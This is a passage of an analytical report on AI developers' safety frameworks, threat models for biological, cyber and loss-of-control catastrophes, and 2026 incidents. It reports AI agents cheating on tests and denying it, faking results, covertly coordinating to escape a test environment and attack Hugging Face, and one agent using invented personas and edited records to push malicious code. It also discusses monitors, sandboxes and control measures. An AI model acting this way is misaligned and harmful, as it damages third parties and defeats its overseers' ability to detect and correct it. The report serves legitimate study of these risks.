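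This is specific enough for outsiders to dispute. Anthropic assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier to making such weapons today. A biologist who thinks the main barrier is getting materials, or producing them in quantity, can challenge that assumption without seeing any secret test results. But the threshold doesn't include how likely it is that such a team exists and wants to kill people, or that police or public health services would stop it.

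Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for weapons, one for misaligned systems that people rely on heavily, and one for the automation of research. None is specifically for cyberattacks, although Amodei's most detailed public warning, in an essay published two months after this version took effect, was about a botnet. The policy lets Anthropic assess other threats as well, so the company may have studied this one, but the policy does not specify what capability should trigger a response to it.

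### Which baseline to use

A developer that measures each new model against the tools already available can miss a gradual increase in danger, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely than the previous model did, and developers add safeguards only when a model raises the risk by more than 15%. No model triggers the rule, yet after ten models the attack is about 2.6 times as likely. If developers measured against a fixed baseline, the second model would trigger the rule because the combined increase would be 21%.

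Developers have a reason not to rely on fixed baselines alone. If a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, a company that holds its own model back may lose customers without making anyone much safer. The Forum notes that OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements then, but only if it confirms that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, says publicly that it has done so, and keeps stronger protections than the rival. The exception is reasonable for one company, but if every company uses it, the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone.

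### The danger with the least detail

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. The danger must have an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and the abilities that would lead to that harm must be measurable. The harm must be severe, impossible with earlier tools, and either immediate or impossible to put right. The first two criteria are close to what critics of the pause letters ask for.

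In 2025, OpenAI did not give their own thresholds to several behaviours that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, including copying itself, resisting shutdown, hiding abilities from testers and undermining safeguards. It listed them as subjects for further research, partly because it considered some of the threat models immature. It did attach some responses to that list, such as requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment when a highly capable model can also act alone for long periods. But requiring a clear pathway before a danger gets its own threshold will tend to give less protection against poorly understood dangers. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would win by a route nobody can foresee would want the opposite rule.

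In its 2026 document for regulators, OpenAI added three tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of this work exploratory. At the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. This definition describes the model's capabilities but doesn't specify what it would do next.

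Anthropic describes slightly more of a pathway. An AI system that does much of the work inside an AI company could influence how the company trains the system's successors, and could tamper with the evidence about whether they are safe. This might make a later catastrophe much more likely without anybody noticing at the time. Anthropic does not describe the catastrophe, but it does describe the actor, its access and its first acts, so the company can see what to guard. It suggests code review, monitoring, limits on what each system can reach, and tests of whether a model can commit sabotage unnoticed.

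### Why the thresholds measure ability instead of risk

A risk threshold could be, for example, a 1% yearly chance of a given disaster. The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Developers have few accident records, a general-purpose model has a vast range of possible uses, and some users will be trying to cause harm. Developers also have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. They can test for a capability threshold and delay expensive safeguards until a model gets close to it.

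These are good reasons to distrust a precise probability, but a company doesn't need accident records to write down the steps of a scenario or the defences an attacker would face. And a capability threshold still depends on a judgement about risk, even if nobody states it. In the hospital example, a limit of $250 million in added yearly losses corresponded to a success rate of 5.5%. A developer could ask experts how high a model would have to score on a test to give criminals that success rate, and set its threshold there, with a margin for error. If it publishes only the score, outsiders can't tell whether it was willing to accept $250 million in losses or $25 billion.

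Anthropic's experience shows why companies hesitate to commit to exact tests. It originally required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, but decided in 2024 that this level did not justify them. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because the best ones changed too often. The threshold for automated research has been especially difficult to set, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February 2026. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. The second condition isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it by as much, since Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at the same rate.

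A company can avoid these arguments by measuring something simpler. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would base shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. Perplexity has no direct link to any particular harm, so a government that used it alone would need a separate threat model to justify its choice of limit.

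### How outsiders marked the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

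Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

Risk modelling falls under risk identification, where the median score was 16% and combining the companies' best practices gave only 47%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

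These marks measure what companies promise on paper more than how safe they are. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do careful work that it doesn't describe. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also work, or worked, at SaferAI, where Malcolm Murray has helped to develop the quantitative risk models that most frameworks lack, so they probably considered such models important. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Readers who doubt the percentages can still confirm the missing definitions of acceptable risk by reading the frameworks.

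Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often accompany important decisions, including decisions to pause. If a company promises only to consider a pause, outsiders can't predict what it will do and would struggle to show afterwards that it broke its promise.

### What developers keep back

An attacker could use a complete threat model for a biological weapon to learn which agent to choose, which steps usually fail and how an AI model could help with them. A complete threat model for a cyberattack might include unpatched flaws. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold some of what critics ask for, and a short public account doesn't show that the private one is equally short. For new weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying pathways and give policymakers its recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

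The danger to the public explains only some of the gaps, however. A terrorist would learn very little from a company's definition of catastrophe, its baseline year or a rough probability range. Anthropic also lists trade secrets, legal duties and personal privacy as reasons for redacting its reports, and readers who see a redaction need to know which reason applies.

Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each must describe the threat models, the evidence about the company's models, the safeguards and the remaining risk. When it introduced the reports, Anthropic (2026) wrote that they would "quantify risk", although its policy asks for an overall assessment and doesn't require a number. Whenever Anthropic redacts part of a report, it must say so, and it tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text.

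Anthropic's rules for outside review are more useful to a sceptic. Reviewers receive everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They have to say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are fair.

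A review of this kind could largely answer Aaronson's complaint about gaps in the story. The public version could give the type of attacker, the number of steps, the step that AI makes easier, and a probability range with its source, while leaving out the agent and the laboratory methods. Aaronson still couldn't check every step himself, but he would know that someone with the relevant knowledge had, and whether they had found a gap.

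Anthropic's policy currently guarantees a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

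OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names the company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board as the bodies that may review or oversee these decisions. Their involvement may well improve the decisions, but critics outside the company need either to read the safety cases or to have a reviewer they have reason to trust.

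### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning severe, large-scale risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. For each risk it identifies, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond what its model has reached, so the company has to describe a more dangerous level of capability in advance. It may add estimates of the risk itself to the tiers, but this measure doesn't require them.

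Nobody has settled what the code's call for "state of the art" risk modelling requires. Until regulators say what they will accept, a company could claim to have complied by building a network of conditional probabilities and testing it against incident data, or by holding a workshop and writing up three scenarios.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to halt at a stated test score than a promise to take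 appropriate measures.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what these two sets of rules have produced so far. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its description of that process includes none of the estimates. OpenAI also keeps a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Those conditions are the test critics have been asking for, and a legislature could require companies to publish them with the dangerous details removed.

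## What tests and incidents show about each step to catastrophe

A developer that accepts a remaining risk usually assumes that some step to catastrophe can't be completed, for example that amateurs can't do the laboratory work or that a model can't get out of its test environment. By December 2026, researchers had published evidence on several such steps from experiments and accidents, and at least one model had already got out of its test environment.

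Most catastrophes cited in calls for a pause fit one of three threat models: a group uses AI to make a biological weapon, attackers use it to cripple computer systems, or AI systems escape their operators' control. Each threat model has five general steps. A step counts as "shown" if an AI system has done its part against real targets or in a controlled trial, and "partly shown" if it has done so only in a simulation, in a weaker form, or with help it wouldn't normally have. A step is "not shown" if no public test or incident demonstrates it. These ratings are not probabilities, which analysts have to estimate for each step.

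### Biological weapons

In the biological threat model, a group that wants to kill many people gets a capable AI model that will help it. The AI model supplies knowledge the group lacks, and the group does the laboratory work, produces the weapon and releases it. The disease then spreads faster than health services can contain it.

Leading AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but building a virus also requires hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with that work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked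 for eight weeks, without any teaching, on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus. The models ran without their safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a person finished the three core tasks. Four people with AI finished them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), so the trial gave no sign that AI helped novices complete the work.

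The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would miss even a tripling, to about 17%, roughly a quarter of the time.

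Other results favored AI. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

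That upper limit makes a very large gain on a single task unlikely, but small gains at each step can compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four would nearly quadruple. The trial showed no sign of a gain that large on the core tasks, and it provides little evidence about a longer chain.

In one task the models often gave wrong answers, and the novices may not have known enough to spot them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. If a lack of hands-on skill held them back, a more knowledgeable chatbot may not help, although better demonstrations or automated equipment might.

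Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants used models from mid-2025 and had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The researchers also provided the laboratory and its materials, and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one project. The study therefore did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory, and its result may not hold for the models of 2026.

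Novices are also only one kind of attacker. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the same model may help a trained biologist much more than a novice. She can tell a good answer from a bad one and already knows how to handle cells. However, this is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, not a measured success rate like those in the trial.

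Nobody has published a test of the last two steps. Natural pandemics show that a disease can kill millions of people, but not that a group could design, produce and release one with AI's help.

### Cyberattacks

A catastrophic cyberattack also has five steps. Attackers get a capable model without effective safeguards, break into a target's network, take control of it, stay ahead of its defenders, and cause catastrophic damage.

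The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed results on the middle of this chain. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder reported that a later version finished in six of ten attempts, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance.

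The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The network was small and weakly protected, and nobody was defending it. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with much stronger protection and no route that its builders had deliberately left open. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible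 with a failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence, but an attacker who can try again doesn't need to succeed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. Any limit on attacking many organisations at once would therefore have to come from something else, such as safeguards on the model or differences between the organisations' networks.

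The result is only limited evidence of how the models would perform against real targets. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had disabled one important Windows defence for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. But the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

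Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Fewer of these caveats may apply to a threat model if the target is a badly protected hospital rather than a military network.

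Tests on real software point to the same gap. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. It solved none of the hardest group. On a separate set of tasks that measure evasion, the score rose only from 51% to 52%. If that pattern holds, models are getting better at breaking in much faster than at avoiding notice, which would make good monitoring more valuable. But a score on a few short tasks is only a rough guide to what would happen over a long attack.

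Booz Allen, an American consultancy, has tested AI models on a network with defences. The test covered an intrusion from first access to full control, and Booz Allen scored the models from network and security logs instead of their own reports. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. This is some evidence that a model can get past defences, though one test network can't represent every security team.

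Access, the first step, doesn't depend only on the best models, because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's filters. AISI found earlier in 2026 that open-weight models were closer behind the leaders on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months. It cautioned that they might not repeat the more recent jumps. Attackers already use AI in some form. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though this doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

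The evidence is weakest for the last step. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed the institute's industrial range in April, when it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, but the later version completed it. Completing an attack on a simulated plant doesn't show that a model could cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. To cause that much harm, attackers would have to damage many places before defenders learned from the first few, or hit something many places depend on, and none of these tests measured either.

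### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Loss of control could begin when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions. The system would then get past the technical limits on it, hide what it is doing or resist correction, and keep running where its operators can't stop it. Finally, it would gain enough power to cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The first step is common. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. In July 2026, cheating on a test led to a much more serious offence.

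OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they had access to an internal store of software packages, where some agents had begun leaving notes for each other during training in May. In early July, agents used the store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to use the store as a message board and had reached the internet through it.

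OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

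In the attack on Hugging Face, agents found login details that people had left exposed on the internet and discovered new flaws in the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and copied four private code repositories. They also divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test because the results would help others.

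Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many could already produce the flags by a shortcut, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check how they got each flag and reject the shortcut. So they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day.

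OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives slightly more weight to agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to get past the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because a company that guards only its answer keys would not remove the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned rewards during training.

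The agents do not seem to have acted out of malice. They joined the attack because it might help the group's research, although agents recognised in their chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts) that it was outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack gathered pace, more than 90% took part.

Evidence for the third step, hiding, is mixed. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked results. All the faking they found was small-scale and easy to spot, and the agents' notes described trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the same tricks could mislead a human reader, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

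OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after it ended. By then, other agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But all the agents depended on computers that people could switch off. Most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By contrast, Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, runs an unmonitored copy of itself.

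### The agents that AISI was testing

On 28 July AISI discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The cases were connected, though, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

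In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had deliberately given this agent internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, so the agent did not break out of anything. The case adds less evidence about escape than the Hugging Face attack, but more about deception, because the targets were people and not a scoring program. AISI could not establish when the agent's behaviour reflected an understanding that those people were real.

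AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) later tested whether a newer model would behave the same way. Other AI models simulated the whole test environment, so nothing the agent did could reach the outside world. GPT-6 Astra, again without its cyber filters, completed an attack on a forbidden target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model did worse on this test, although more capable models might have been expected to follow instructions better.

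### Bad testing or a warning?

A sceptic can read all this as a failure of testing and security that better engineering would mostly fix. OpenAI gave extremely persistent agents tasks they couldn't complete, removed safeguards that its customers' models have, and left a shared system within the agents' reach. It also ignored warnings. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings.

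The sceptics also have some evidence about ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI says this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" once he learned that the agents had open internet access and no cyber filters.

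Others stress that the agents were not trying to do harm. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

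Others accept nearly all of these facts but draw the opposite conclusion. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot". People who hold this view point out that no human told the agents to attack anyone, that the agents recognised they were out of bounds, and that hundreds of them cooperated anyway. Bad test design doesn't fully explain AISI's incident either. Some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, and OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

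The hundredfold reduction is only partly reassuring. If a model attacked infrastructure in 1% of unprotected runs, cutting that rate a hundredfold would still leave 100 attacks per million runs. The real number could be much lower, because most customers never ask for anything like ExploitGym. But developers run their newest models internally before all the customer protections are in place, and the Hugging Face attack began during such internal use.

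The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a threat model has to include the defences actually in place, even if they should have been better. The sceptics are right that July's agents pursued a petty goal and that simple measures would have stopped them early, but their opponents are right that a system can break through its limits without a grand ambition. The incident is therefore good evidence for the first two steps of loss of control and weak evidence for the last two, since agents pursuing a better test score have no obvious reason to seize power once they get it.

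If the sceptics are right that the problem was mainly test design, attacks of this kind should almost disappear once developers remove impossible tasks, close off shared systems and watch agents as they work. If the attacks continue in tests that agents can pass honestly, that would weaken the sceptics' case considerably. The September simulation is slight evidence against them, but it measured what a model attempts with its filters off, not whether better safeguards would contain it.

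### From escape to catastrophe

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addressed the later steps. It concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause an irreversible loss of control, but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own for longer. It also noted that models had become better at telling tests from real use. The attack on Hugging Face five months later showed that agents can escape a test environment. That is much easier than escaping human control permanently, so the attack doesn't overturn the report's conclusion, but it does make the gap between current capabilities and those needed for permanent escape look smaller than it might have in February.

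The most systematic study of the final step is by Vermeer and colleagues at RAND. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. For each of three routes to extinction, they worked out what killing everyone would physically require and then what an AI would have to contribute.

RAND researchers found no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they couldn't rule extinction out either. People live in many places and adapt, which makes the last survivors very hard to reach. A germ that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping without being noticed, and the ability to survive without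 people to maintain it.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for the third, since one agent tried to trick a real person into helping it. They provide no evidence that any system has human extinction as a goal or could keep its own power stations and chip factories running. But the study sets a very high bar. Most threat models for a smaller catastrophe require neither that goal nor that ability, and a terrorist group could supply the intent to kill.

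For amateurs trying to build a biological weapon, the weakest step is the laboratory work, where a trial did not find a benefit from AI. For a skilled team, it is probably production and release. The cyberattack chain is strongest in its middle steps and weakest at the step from a break-in to mass damage. The loss-of-control chain is weakest at the point where the system has to survive people's efforts to shut it down, and developers could test for early signs of that ability. These estimates come from different kinds of sources, so the same mark doesn't mean exactly the same thing in every chain.

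| Threat model | Step | Main evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A group gets a capable model that will help | Open-weight models run without a developer's filters, but trail the best | Partly shown |
| | The model supplies missing knowledge | Models beat experts on written tests; novices often got wrong answers on one task | Partly shown |
| | The group does the laboratory work | 5.2% of novices finished with AI and 6.6% without, using mid-2025 models | Not shown; weakest link for novices |
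| | It produces and releases the weapon | No public test | Not shown; probably the weakest link for skilled teams |
| | The disease outruns health services | Natural pandemics only | Not shown for a weapon made with AI |
| Cyberattack | Attackers get a capable model without effective safeguards | AI-assisted attacks on governments, with the AI's share unclear | Partly shown |
| | They break into the target | Agents entered Hugging Face from the internet | Shown |
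| | They take control of its network | Administrator access at Hugging Face; every completed Astra run on AISI's hardest range | Shown |
| | They stay ahead of defenders | One model beat Booz Allen's defended test network; AISI's ranges had no security team | Partly shown |
| | They cause catastrophic damage | A simulated industrial attack; no real event on this scale | Not shown; weakest link |
| Loss of control | The system acts against its operators' intentions | Cheating by all five models that AISI tested; the OpenAI and AISI incidents of July 2026 | Shown |
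| | It gets past technical limits | OpenAI's agents reached the internet and other companies' systems | Shown |
| | It hides its actions or resists correction | Small-scale faked results; fake identities and edited activity | Partly shown |
| | It keeps running where operators can't stop it | None; the agents depended on computers that people could switch off | Not shown; weakest link |
| | It gains the power to cause an irreversible catastrophe | None; RAND found large obstacles to extinction but couldn't rule it out | Not shown |

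## What the pauses of 2026 led companies to specify

Supporters of a pause predict that developers will describe the dangers of their systems properly if they have to stop work until they do. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, which allows a first, rough check of that prediction. They mainly halted tests of hacking ability and parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results.

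### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller runs and tests continued, so Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), is too broad. The article itself refers to "some aspects" of training.

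OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, but did not say how much. Its security conditions were more specific. Code written by a model now has to run in a stronger sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. If monitoring programs detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

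The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and described two ways it could cause severe harm. Malicious users could use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself, including during development.

On misuse by users, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Other filters and account checks would then have to stop him.

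To assess the model's own conduct, OpenAI based a test on the July attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding infrastructure open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations later that month, however, Astra attacked forbidden targets far more often than Sol. Both organisations tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the two tests offered different temptations. A test modelled on the last incident can show whether a new model would repeat it, but a model that passes could still misbehave in other ways.

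Part of the specification came before this pause and helped cause it, since OpenAI had promised in 2025 to safeguard any Critical model during development. OpenAI also had to build and test Astra to learn that it had reached that level, which makes it harder to argue that such risks can be specified without building the systems.

### Anthropic's pause in summer and its freeze in April

Anthropic's pause followed the incident at AISI and three others that it disclosed on 30 July. In those three, Claude models got into real computer systems during outside tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk training environments, which are practice tasks and the programs that score them.

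By 31 August the tests were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for human review or a better monitoring program. Outside testers now had to agree to new practices, such as checking that a task can be solved and having the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They also had to phrase limits as instructions, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open. In the July incidents, Anthropic's models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

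The same post reports an experiment that comes closer to testing a mechanism than anything in OpenAI's announcements. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' infrastructure, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a scoring program, gave advice on making biological weapons. In the hacking simulations, neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that faulty scoring can cause such behaviour. Anthropic does not claim it is the only cause, and the simulated attacks are far less serious than a catastrophe.

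Anthropic had also made a less conspicuous pause in April, before it discovered any of the July incidents. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real thinking. So it froze all changes to its environments for about a month, without halting training altogether. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, wrote a specification that all environments must follow, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review.

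That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria for when each team could return. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this as news from the August response, but most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic made these changes in April, so the summer's incidents can't have caused them. The incidents may have led it to publish the changes, though, since its account of the freeze appeared about four months later, in the same post as its response to the incidents.

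### OpenAI in September

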